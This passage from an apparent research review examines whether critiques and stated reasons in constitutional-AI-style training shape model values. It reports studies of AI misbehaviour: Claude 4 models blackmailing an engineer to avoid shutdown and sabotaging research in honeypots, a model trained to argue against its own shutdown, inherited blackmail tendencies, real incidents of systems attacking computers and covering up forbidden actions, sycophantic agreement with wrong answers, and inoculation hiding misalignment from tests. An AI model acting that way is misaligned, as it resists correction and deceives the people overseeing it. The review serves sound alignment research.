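A separate question is how much of a critique's reasoning survives any of these routes. Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much they compress feedback, from those that keep the whole critique to those that keep one number, and note that the field has no formal guarantees about when feedback in words helps. They suggest that rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much a signal loses in compression, might one day measure what is left of a critique after it is reduced to a score. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, but there is no useful lower limit. The update formula would look the same whether critiques decided every label in a dataset or none of them. Testing whether they had an effect requires removing or changing them and checking whether the revisions and labels change.

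## Experiments that remove the critique

The simplest way to test the second link is to delete the critique and see whether the revision changes. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had models of several sizes revise harmful answers both with and without writing a critique first. A preference model trained on people's judgements of harmlessness then scored both sets of revisions.

For small models, the critiqued revisions generally scored higher. For large models, there was no noticeable difference according to the paper's main text, but the critiqued revisions were "always slightly better" according to the graph's caption. Both descriptions fit a tiny but consistent advantage for the critiqued revisions.

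The experiment examined only the text of the revisions, so it doesn't show how a model trained on the direct ones would have behaved. Harmlessness scores also capture little about the reasons given in a revision. Two revisions might both refuse to help with the wifi, one citing privacy and the other the law, and they could get the same score while teaching a model different things.

Bai and colleagues also read samples from their largest model and found that its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally more harmless than the original answers. For example, the first critique in the grocery-theft sample is that the answer recommends stealing cheap items like candy, which could harm lower-income communities. The revision mentions neither point. It calls stealing unethical and illegal and suggests food banks, which the critique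 never brought up. But in the third round, the critique is that the answer should discourage theft more strongly, and the revision adds "Please do not commit a crime."

The hope that critiques would make the model's reasoning more transparent also depends on the second link. If a large model would have written the same revision without its critique, an overseer who reads the critique may learn nothing about what caused the revision.

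### Principles, clamps and stock phrases

A less direct test in the same paper varied the number of principles, which did not noticeably affect how harmless the revisions were. This is weak evidence that the principles had no effect, because the test didn't vary their content. Almost any of the sixteen would lead a model to stop recommending theft. The researchers expected a larger set to produce more varied revisions, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but they didn't measure this.

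The second stage includes something like another removal experiment, because the researchers trained models on labels produced with and without written reasoning. In people's comparisons, the model trained on the reasoned labels seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. But the two versions also used different feedback models, and the researchers clamped only the reasoned labels, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the reasoning.

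The clamp also limited the reasoning's effect on the labels. Limits of 20 and 80 per cent improved results slightly, and limits of 40 and 60 improved them further. Most reasoned labels were extreme before clamping, so the narrower limits must have turned them into either 40 or 60, and strong and weak arguments alike would have moved the label 10 points from even.

When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one over-trained model firmly rejected the idea, then added the stock reassurance typical of such models: "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and their impression was that behaviour improved. If they were right, the wording of a principle can change what a model learns even in a stage that needs no critiques.

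### Critiques that miss the harm

A critique can also fail by not noticing anything wrong. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They first removed the models' tendency to refuse by suppressing a single direction in their internal activity. They then had each model answer 90 harmful requests, then critique and rewrite each answer.

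The answers of two models built on Meta's Llama became much less harmful after revision. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved less, mostly because their critiques often failed to identify the harm. Some critiques suggested improvements to a harmful answer, which could have made it more dangerous. Llama-3.1 often identified the harm, but then added warnings to the answer while leaving the harmful content in place.

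Bad critiques tended to come with bad revisions, but this doesn't show that the revisions depended on the critiques. A model that misses the harm when it critiques may also miss it when it revises, and the study had no condition without critiques. The revision prompt also included an instruction to refuse harmful questions, which alone could have caused a refusal. The study only prompted models and did not train any on the revisions.

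### Decoration or silent reasoning

The 2022 result in large models has two obvious explanations. One is that the critique doesn't affect the revision. The model removes harmful content because it was told to, and it may have settled on a refusal before writing any critique. The other is that a large model told to revise does internally the reasoning that a small one has to write down. Either would explain why removing the written critique leaves the revision much the same.

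If the model does the same reasoning silently, the critique may still describe that reasoning correctly and help an overseer predict what the model will do. A decorative critique has no such value. Deleting the critique should change little in either case, so a removal experiment can't distinguish the two.

The pattern across model sizes somewhat supports silent reasoning, because critiques help small models, which would be odd if they played no part in the revisions. But the large models may have had little room to improve, as their direct revisions may already have scored near the top of the scale. Bai and colleagues warn that preference-model scores become less reliable there.

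The inaccurate critiques are evidence against the silent-reasoning explanation, at least in its simple form. If a critique is wrong and the revision is good, something other than the critique's reasoning produced the revision. A critique may still get the main point right and the details wrong. The grocery critique, for example, correctly said that the answer helps someone commit a crime. But in that case only the main point could be the reason for the revision, and the log doesn't show which part of the critique that is.

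The models may also do little reasoning at all. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) examined models instructed to revise toxic text without outside feedback. The instruction worked, but the models tended to add text and leave the toxic phrases in, much as Llama-3.1 added warnings. *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) describes earlier work in which models' answers came to look moral while their internal states showed no obvious reduction in immorality. An instruction to revise may trigger a shallow habit, which would also persist without the critique.

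### Replacing the critique with a wrong one

Changing what a critique says can reveal more than removing it. A model that reasons silently without a critique may still follow one when it is given one. If so, a wrong critique should change the revision, even though removing the critique does not.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, ran such an experiment on writing tasks. A model with 8 billion weights revised its own first drafts, which had scored 72.33 on average. The researchers changed only the feedback it received:

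| Feedback given to the reviser | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| The critique written for this draft | 2.78 |

The content of the critique clearly mattered here. A fluent critique of someone else's draft was worse than none, so the benefit didn't come from having more text to read or from the suggestion that something was wrong. But Kim and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train the critic in the last two rows to write critiques that this particular reviser would follow and benefit from. With an ordinary critic, a much larger model without this training, the gain was only 1.49, and the reviser achieved about two thirds of that with no critique. Critics in self-training loops usually lack this training too.

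The study also gives a reason not to judge a critique log by how good the critiques look. Across 1,000 writing tasks, replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the rated quality of the critiques by 0.13 on a ten-point scale, but the same 8-billion-parameter reviser followed them 0.22 points less closely. For a story about martial arts and calligraphy, the larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives and ending, and the reviser adopted only isolated pieces. The smaller critic asked for a former rival and a bigger role for the mentor, and the reviser largely complied. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) similarly reports that the critiques human raters liked best did not reliably lead to better revisions.

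For reasoning tasks, *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that an explicit self-critique stage improved revisions in most settings. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) changed the critiques and then trained models on the result. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, they trained a model to produce a corrected solution from a problem, its own flawed attempt and a larger model's critique. At test time the model saw only the problem. For about 10,000 problems, they made three training sets with the same attempts and corrected solutions but different critiques. One had the real critiques, one had critiques of unrelated problems, and one repeated a fixed sentence saying that the answer was wrong. They trained with three random seeds in each condition because chance variation between training runs can look like an effect.

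On problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition, the model trained with real critiques scored 31.7 per cent, compared with 26.7 for the fixed sentence and 18.3 for unrelated critiques. The model had scored 22.5 before training, so the unrelated critiques lowered its score. These scores are imprecise because the test has only 40 problems, so a difference of 5 points is two problems. On an easier test, all three models scored between 85.5 and 85.7, about the same as before training. If the researchers had used only the easier test, they would have concluded that critiques make no difference. The 2022 experiment could have missed an effect for the same reason, if refusing to help a thief is too easy a test of ethics.

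Kapusuzoglu and colleagues kept the critique in the model's input during training, so it could directly affect the update. The critiques in the 2022 pipeline can't do this, so an experiment testing their effect has to change them before the model writes its revisions.

### The nearest experiment on values

Few experiments of this kind have studied values. In 2025, *C3AI* noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained with a constitution follows a specific principle in it. There still seems to be no published experiment that removes or replaces the critiques in this kind of training, trains a model on each version and compares the models' values.

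Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, come closest. They wrote four constitutions. One judges actions by their consequences, one by duties that hold whatever the consequences, and one by the virtues of a rational agent. The fourth tells the model to be a subordinate that leaves all goals to humans. A 405-billion-parameter model critiqued and revised answers to the same prompts under each constitution. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the results.

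The four constitutions led to similar behaviour on ordinary safety questions. When one prompt asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the revised answer was a refusal under all four. Every trained model was also far safer than the starting model, which had given unsafe answers more than 90 per cent of the time. But the models differed when asked whether they would endorse various ethical statements. Training on the consequences constitution made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, and training on the duty constitution did the reverse. Results for the other two were harder to interpret, because the starting model already agreed with virtue ethics and the model trained on the subordinate constitution often hedged.

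So the choice of principles can affect what a model professes, even when it doesn't affect whether the model refuses. This suggests that a harmlessness score was the wrong measure for detecting an effect of the critiques. But the experiment doesn't show that the critiques caused this effect. The large model used the constitution both to critique and to revise, so the principles could have influenced the revisions directly. In the co-worker example, the third critique under each constitution only praises the answer, yet the model revises the answer again.

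The test of values also resembled the training text. Under the duty constitution, the final answer about the co-worker tells the user that the rightness of an action doesn't depend on producing good outcomes. A model trained on hundreds of such answers might agree with a statement about duty because the wording is familiar. The result would be more convincing if the models also made different choices in cases that didn't mention ethical theory.

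### A design with four arms

A stronger experiment would change the critiques before revision, train a separate model on each set of revisions, and measure each model's values. To test whether privacy critiques make a model more protective of privacy, the training prompts should include cases where privacy conflicts with another principle, such as protecting children. For example, a father might ask for help reading his daughter's messages because he fears she is meeting an adult she knows only online. A privacy critique would push the answer towards caution, and a child-safety critique towards helping him.

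All four arms use the same first answers and revision instruction. The reviser gets the real privacy critique in the first arm, no critique in the second, a privacy critique of a different answer in the third, and a critique of the same answer under the child-safety principle in the fourth. The developer discards the critiques, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model on each set of revisions, and tests the copies on new conflicts. The outcome is how much more often each copy sides with privacy than it did before training, in percentage points.

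All the numbers in this table are invented, to show two ways the experiment might turn out:

| Critique given to the reviser | Shift towards privacy, outcome A | Shift towards privacy, outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Real privacy critique | 20 | 20 |
| None | 17 | 17 |
| Privacy critique of another answer | 16 | 6 |
| Child-safety critique of this answer | 15 | −8 |

In outcome A, removing the critique reduces the 20-point shift towards privacy by 3 points, and replacing it with one based on a different principle reduces it by 5. The log would contain thousands of relevant, well-written privacy critiques, but three quarters of the shift would have happened even if every critique had been about child safety. Those 15 points must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the revision instruction or the reviser's earlier training.

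In outcome B, removing the critique gives the same result as before, a shift of 17 points. But the child-safety critique now turns the trained model against privacy, and the gap between the two principles is 28 points. We would expect this from a reviser that follows critiques when it has them and supplies similar reasons when it doesn't. A developer who only removed the critique would have seen a 3-point difference, even though the critique has a strong influence.

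Outcome A would leave open whether the reviser ignores all reasons or reasons silently about privacy and disregards the critique. The developer could test this by also changing the principle in the revision instruction while keeping the critique fixed. If the revisions follow the changed instruction, the principle affects them without acting through the critique. This would still fail the reason-traceability criterion, which requires the change to follow from the critique.

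The result could be misleading if the revision instruction itself prompts the changes that the critique is being tested for. In *Beyond Preferences*, the reviser never sees the principle and must use only the critique, but its instruction also tells it to refuse unsafe requests, so it would probably refuse many of them regardless of the critique. The developer should also train on all the revisions, because filtering them can make the arms more alike. Kim and colleagues kept only the revisions that a judge preferred to the first draft. Their special critic beat the ordinary one by 1.29 points when they scored every revision, but by only 0.55 once they had trained models on the filtered ones.

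Results from the arm with critiques of other answers also need careful interpretation. In both swap experiments, a mismatched critique did worse than general advice, presumably because it confused the model. A drop in that arm therefore combines the loss of the right reason with the harm done by a wrong one. The child-safety arm is easier to interpret because its critique is about the right answer and makes sense.

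Finally, each arm needs several training runs with different random seeds, preferably with newly written critiques and revisions each time. If results within an arm have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two arms with $n$ runs each has a standard error of $2\sqrt{2/n}$. With one run per arm that is 2.8 points, and the 3-point gap in outcome A could easily be chance. With five runs per arm it is about 1.3 points, which makes the 5-point gap hard to attribute to chance and the 3-point gap fairly convincing. The settings published for *Beyond Preferences* list a single seed.

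Four arms with five runs each make twenty training runs, which is feasible for small models. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues needed about eight GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-weight model on 100,000 examples, and Del Pinal and colleagues used only 1,000 examples per model. Repeating the experiment with large revisers would take more compute, but the 2022 result suggests that small revisers can't stand in for them.

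## Experiments that keep the behaviour and change the reason

The four-arm design changes the critiques, which the developer discards before training. A developer can also keep a reason in the training answer, or state it in the prompt before the answer, so that its words enter the update directly. Researchers can then test the third link by training copies of a model on the same behaviour with different reasons attached. These experiments provide the best evidence so far that reasons can have a causal effect in training.

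### The same insecure code, for a class

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on answers that contained code with security holes. The trained models wrote insecure code and also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to broad bad behaviour. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the finding, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

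The original study had two control conditions. In one, the models learned from secure code. In the other, the code was insecure, but the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. Neither produced broad misalignment. Insecure code can't have been enough to cause it, because the teaching condition also contained insecure code. That condition differed in the code's purpose. A flawed program helps a lecturer who asked for one but harms a shopkeeper who wanted a working website. The models apparently learned something from the harm as well as from the code.

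In this experiment, only the user states the reason. Training makes the same kind of answer more likely in both conditions, but the request before it differs. So a reason can change what a model learns even if it appears only in the text the model reads.

### How a stated reason can limit a lesson

Later work suggests why the request matters so much. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The trained model also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary chat. In a second run, the researchers kept the same answers but added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." (A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message.) When they removed the prompt for testing, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. After training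 with a system prompt about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

The system prompt already makes one feature of the answers more likely, so training has less to teach the model about that feature. In fine-tuning, the model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. Each update then pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability. Suppose the first Spanish word has a probability of 0.02 after a maths question alone, and 0.95 when the system prompt also tells the model to speak Spanish. The push is then proportional to 0.98 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that data that surprises the model less puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour everywhere, though they don't consider this explanation complete.

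They then tried the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, and another contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples substantially lowered the rate of misaligned answers for all three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A placebo prompt, which described a model that writes code for users but didn't mention any flaws, did not prevent the misalignment. The added sentence therefore has to describe the behaviour.

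"You are evil" is hardly a reason in the ordinary sense. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) give a better example in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on arithmetic problems for which the user had always proposed a correct solution. The training answers praised the user and confirmed the solution. Two reasons fit this behaviour equally well: the solution is correct, or users like to hear that they are right. After ordinary training, the model tended to confirm wrong solutions too. The researchers then added a sentence to the training prompts, telling the model that the user's solution was correct or that the model should behave as if it were. Most such sentences made the trained model less likely to confirm wrong solutions, both on these problems and on unfamiliar tasks.

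The added sentence was true of every example, and the answers stayed the same. It stated the innocent reason for those answers, and the model learned less of the other reason. Each instruction mainly limited the behaviour it described. Instructions to praise the user reduced the amount of praise after training, but mostly failed to reduce agreement with wrong solutions.

An auditor may struggle to infer a model's lessons from stated reasons, because small changes in wording can matter a lot. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but adding "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much worse, a difference few human readers would expect. How strongly a prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before any training was a better guide to its protective effect. The correlation between the two was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the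 model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. None of the prompts made this model cheat on coding tests, yet some still protected it, so surprise can't fully explain the effect.

Inoculation may also hide a trait that it seems to prevent. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt mentioning code security could bring back broad misalignment in inoculated models. They saw similar patterns in models trained on the insecure code requested for teaching, and they consider the teaching request a form of inoculation. On this reading, those models learned from the stated purpose to misbehave only in certain contexts. A developer who tested them only with ordinary questions would wrongly conclude that their values hadn't changed.

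### Refusals with and without ethical reasoning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence from Anthropic's own training. The company had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very unethically in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured this with three honeypots, which are scenarios that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. The three offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time.

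The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training the model on good behaviour in similar scenarios. Claude generated many such scenarios, and a language model acting as judge kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Selecting transcripts with the preference model used in Anthropic's reinforcement learning lowered it even less, which the researchers attribute to the preference model judging such cases poorly.

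The researchers next added an instruction to Claude's system prompt while it wrote the answers, for instance to value honesty or to leave important decisions to humans. They deleted this instruction before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The answers now contained more explicit reasoning about ethics and values. Training on answers produced with the best instruction, which combined several of these themes, lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. The researchers repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

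| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Rate of taking the bait |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Bait resisted, no added instruction | 30 million | 15% |
| Bait resisted, more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row, the advice dataset, may be the most important. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains why that decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. Training on conversations like this matched the result of training on 28 times as much data built to resemble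 the test.

The advice data contained no examples of the model itself refusing to blackmail anyone, so the model can't have learned to imitate such refusals. Something more general must have carried over. The advice-trained model also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct. By contrast, training on scenarios resembling the honeypots didn't reduce misconduct on audits that the training hadn't targeted. The third link requires a lesson about as general as the reason, and the advice data came closer to providing one than the honeypot-like scenarios did.

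### What else changed along with the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their comparisons don't fully separate the two. They published excerpts from two of the transcripts that resemble the honeypots. In the first, produced without an added instruction, an assistant that assesses damage to fishing boats could sabotage a rival system. It refuses, citing its integrity and the unpredictable risks. In the second, produced with the best instruction, an assistant could falsify performance data. Instead of falsifying it, the assistant lists its obligations at length, then plans to document the situation, object openly to an unfair measure and go through proper channels. The second assistant gives more reasons than the first, but it also does more, so a model might learn from its conduct as well as from its explanation.

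One comparison in the advice data looks closer to a self-critique loop. In the last step of producing the data, a new instance of Claude read each conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, then rewrote the answer to fit that section better. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model took the bait 19 per cent of the time. When they instead skipped an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, the rate was only 2 per cent, within the margin of error of the full procedure.

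Since the model began at 22 per cent, training on the unrewritten answers had very little effect, even though Claude had drafted them with an instruction to follow the constitution. The rewriting clearly mattered, but the experiment compared it only with no rewriting, and a rewrite can change an answer's advice, tone and thoroughness as well as its reasons. Isolating the effect of a critique would require keeping the rewriting and removing or replacing the critique, as Bai and colleagues did when they found little difference for large models. The two results are compatible, because rewriting by a principle can be very valuable even if a written critique adds nothing to it.

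In these experiments, "reasoning" means the explanation that the assistant shows to the user. When the researchers made the datasets, they switched off Claude's extended thinking, the private working-out that it can write before an answer. Nobody checked whether the reasons in the training text had produced the answers. Even if all the reasons were post-hoc rationalisations, they could still have taught the next model something useful, just as a law student can learn to reason well from a judgment whose author had decided the case before writing it.

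Kutasov and colleagues also tried a "ruthless" instruction, which describes an assistant that stops at nothing to achieve its goals. Putting it in front of highly ethical answers during training reduced misconduct further. This is inoculation in reverse, because the instruction makes good behaviour more surprising, which makes the update larger. The result is awkward for any simple account of reasons, since the text in the prompt affected the training in the opposite direction to its meaning. A log that recorded this instruction as the reason for the model's improvement would identify the cause correctly, even though the instruction would be absurd as a justification for behaving better.

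Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a full explanation of why several of their methods work.

### How much depends on what the reason says

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on a much simpler behaviour, where they could control the text more tightly. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on maths solutions with the final answer in a box. They wanted it to box its answers to other questions too, such as requests for gift ideas. In some conditions they put a fixed sentence before each solution. The reason was "I always put my final answer in" a box, and the neutral sentence was "This is one question from a larger set of problems." Each figure in the table is an average over three training runs.

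| Training text | Boxed answers to non-maths questions |
|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.3% |
| Neutral sentence, then solution | 62.5% |
| Reason, then solution | 94.5% |
| Reason, then solution, with no training on the box itself | 97.4% |

Stating the reason turned a habit confined to maths into a nearly universal one. In the last condition, the program left the boxed answer out when it computed updates, so none of them directly rewarded writing a box. The model learned to state the policy and then acted on it.

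The neutral sentence, however, produced 52 of the 84 percentage points that the reason added, or 62 per cent of the gain, without mentioning boxes. Other filler sentences did less well, and the weakest reached a rate of 21.5 per cent, about 13 per cent of the gain. Depending on which filler is the baseline, the meaning of the reason accounts for between 38 and 87 per cent of its effect. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the neutral sentence's effect. The model may have learned to write the sentence before any answer and a box after the sentence. If so, any familiar opening could serve as a cue.

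The same worry applies to the real reason. When the researchers began the model's answer with the sentence about boxes, it became more likely to use a box, because models tend to continue in line with what they have already written. Ethical reasoning could work similarly. After training on the advice data, Claude Sonnet 4 responded to the blackmail scenario by listing its options, rejecting blackmail as a violation of privacy, and accepting the shutdown. It may have come to care more about privacy, or it may have acquired a habit of writing ethical analysis, which then steered the rest of its response. An overseer might be content with either, but in the second case the good behaviour depends on the model writing the analysis every time.

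de la Fuente and Conmy also studied two behaviours closer to values. For concern about animals, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on advice about food, pets and pest control. GPT-4.1 wrote a first set of answers and a second set that made the case for animal welfare more explicit. For a third set, it kept the practical recommendations from the second but replaced the concern for animals with ordinary practical reasons. This is almost exactly the comparison that the third link calls for, with the same recommendation and a different reason.

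On 200 new prompts, models trained on either of the first two sets showed more concern for animals than the untrained model or the one trained on practical reasons. They also answered normally where animals were irrelevant, such as when someone asked for help setting up a software project. This is some evidence of the sensitivity that philosophers require of an intentional act. But the judge scored how much concern each answer expressed, and the practical training answers had expressed none. The result shows that a model trained on a reason will give that reason again. It doesn't show whether the model would also recommend a kinder mousetrap when practical considerations favour a crueller one.

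The third behaviour, arguing against being shut down, was unwelcome. The researchers trained a model to do this, and in conversations with a simulated user it argued most strongly when the training answers had explained why its survival mattered. In one test, the model played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for only a short incident note, but the model recommended keeping itself available, citing the context it had built up. Explaining a behaviour seems to strengthen bad lessons as well as good ones, so both would meet a criterion that only requires reasons.

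The results also depended on which model wrote the reasons. Starting from the same first answers, the researchers had either GPT-4.1 or the small model make the reasons more explicit. GPT-4.1's versions produced stronger concern for animals and stronger self-preservation, but they also worsened the small model's performance on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found a related effect in Google's Gemini, which had picked up a tendency to blackmail from training on another model's answers. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the blackmail, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. They don't yet know which features of the answers carry the behaviour. If an author's style can pass on a tendency to blackmail, some of the benefit of well-reasoned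 answers may also come from features other than the reasons.

### Reasons taught before the behaviour

Developers can also teach the principles first and the behaviour afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write large numbers of documents about its constitution, in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and added fictional stories that describe both the thinking and the actions of well-behaved AI systems. They trained a model on this material, then on a small amount of ordinary chat data. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or situations like the test.

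Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn what values a character called Claude holds without fully treating them as its own.

Model Spec Midtraining, a method by Li and colleagues (2026), also trains a model first on synthetic documents and then on answers that apply a written specification. As de la Fuente and Conmy describe it, one version taught Qwen3-32B to answer from a philosophy centred on impermanence. This specification should make a model less self-interested. Li and colleagues tested this with two scenarios in which the model could let someone die or copy itself out of its owners' control, and compared the full method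 with fine-tuning on the answers alone.

de la Fuente and Conmy took the two trained models and continued training both on harmless, unrelated examples. Misconduct rose again in both. At its worst point, the model that had only been fine-tuned had lost 88 per cent of its improvement over the original model, while the one that had started with the documents had lost 39 per cent. These figures come from one run of each, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Since a value change has to last, the result counts in favour of teaching the background first. It doesn't settle whether the explanations in the documents were responsible or just the additional training on the same theme.

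### Where the lessons stop

In December 2026, seven months after Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) gave a less optimistic view in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also refers to real incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

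This is consistent with the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues showed that explained behaviour carries over better than unexplained behaviour, but it may still not carry over very far. Their main tests were three fictional scenarios and an automated audit, mostly on mid-sized and small Claude models, and they warned that other situations might still bring out serious misconduct. Lindsey's assessment should lower our confidence that a model trained on good reasons has adopted them in general. A developer who finds privacy arguments throughout the training answers still has to test whether the model protects privacy when it is writing code, running a company's email or talking to someone it has reason to dislike.

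Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If training on reasons works partly by getting a model to write an ethical analysis before it acts, as it did with the sentence about boxes, the effect could weaken in models that no longer need to write first. An experimenter could check this by comparing the action the model chooses immediately with the one it chooses after writing an explanation.

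### Reasons in the training text and reasons in the log

A variation on the insecure-code experiment can show the problem with a critique log. Suppose a developer notes beside every example that the code is for a security class, but trains the model only on the request and the insecure answer. The log then contains an innocent and possibly true reason for each example. But the model is trained on the same kind of text that made other models broadly misaligned, and the notes can't prevent this effect because they aren't part of that text.

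In *Teaching Claude Why*, the deleted instructions were in the same position as the critiques in the 2022 pipeline, while the model learned directly from the explanations in the answers. An auditor who wants to know which reasons a model has learned from should therefore read the training answers before the log. In the 2022 examples, the training answers include the point about privacy but not the grocery critique's point about lower-income communities.

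Finding a reason in the training text isn't enough either, because it may have worked as a cue, like the neutral sentence about a larger set of problems. A developer could test this for privacy by making a second version of the training data in which every answer about the wifi still refuses, but for practical reasons, such as a slow connection or a password the neighbour will soon change. The developer would train one copy of the model on each version, ask both for help reading a flatmate's letters, and score only whether they help, not what they say about privacy. If the copy trained on privacy reasons refuses more often, those reasons taught it something beyond the refusals. That result still wouldn't be evidence that the critiques mattered, because it wouldn't show how the privacy reasons got into the revisions.

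## Tests of whether the verdict comes before the reason

When privacy reasons appear in a set of revisions, the log will usually contain critiques about privacy too. But if a model rejects the wifi answer out of habit, and then writes about privacy because critiques of hacking tend to mention it, the critique is a post-hoc rationalisation. The log looks the same in that case, even though the first link, from principle to critique, has failed.

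People do something similar. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed psychological experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and argued that people who explain their own judgements often name a plausible cause without having observed the real one. In one experiment they describe, people wrote essays against their own views with little reason to do so, and their opinions shifted towards what they had written. When the experimenters asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions.

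Such explanations can still be correct, because the plausible cause is often the real one. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If the same holds for language models, a critique log will be most accurate about obvious cases and least accurate when something odd decided the verdict, such as which of two answers came first. Overseers most need the log in these unusual cases. Other psychologists have disputed how far Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion extends, and models may differ from people. But researchers can look inside a model before it starts to explain itself, and they can alter what they find there.

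### Predicting the verdict before the model writes

A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recomputes in each layer. A linear probe predicts something from these numbers by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to test whether a model's final answer could be predicted before it wrote any reasoning. They applied the probes to the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step".

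They tested five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and task, they ran 500 questions and sorted the activations by the answer that the model eventually gave. If $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ is the average of the activations that preceded a yes, and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ the average of those that preceded a no, then the probe is the difference between them:

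$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

The score of a new question is the cosine of the angle between its activations $x$ and the direction $w$. Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging $(2, 1)$ before a yes and $(0, 1)$ before a no. Then $w = (2, 0)$. A question with activations $(1.5, 1)$ scores 0.83, which suggests a yes, and one with $(-0.5, 1)$ scores $-0.45$, which suggests a no.

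Cox and colleagues tested the probes on 500 further questions and measured their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows the range of AUCs across the five models and how much writing out the reasoning changed the models' accuracy.

| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning, in points |
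|---|---|---|
| Is this conduct socially acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 |

The first task is the closest to what a critic does in a self-training loop, and on that task the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote a word. The reasoning did little for accuracy, which fell slightly in four of the five models. The probes did much worse on logical deduction, where most of the models needed the reasoning. This contrast makes the result more credible, because a probe that had only picked up a quirk of the prompt format should have done well on every task.

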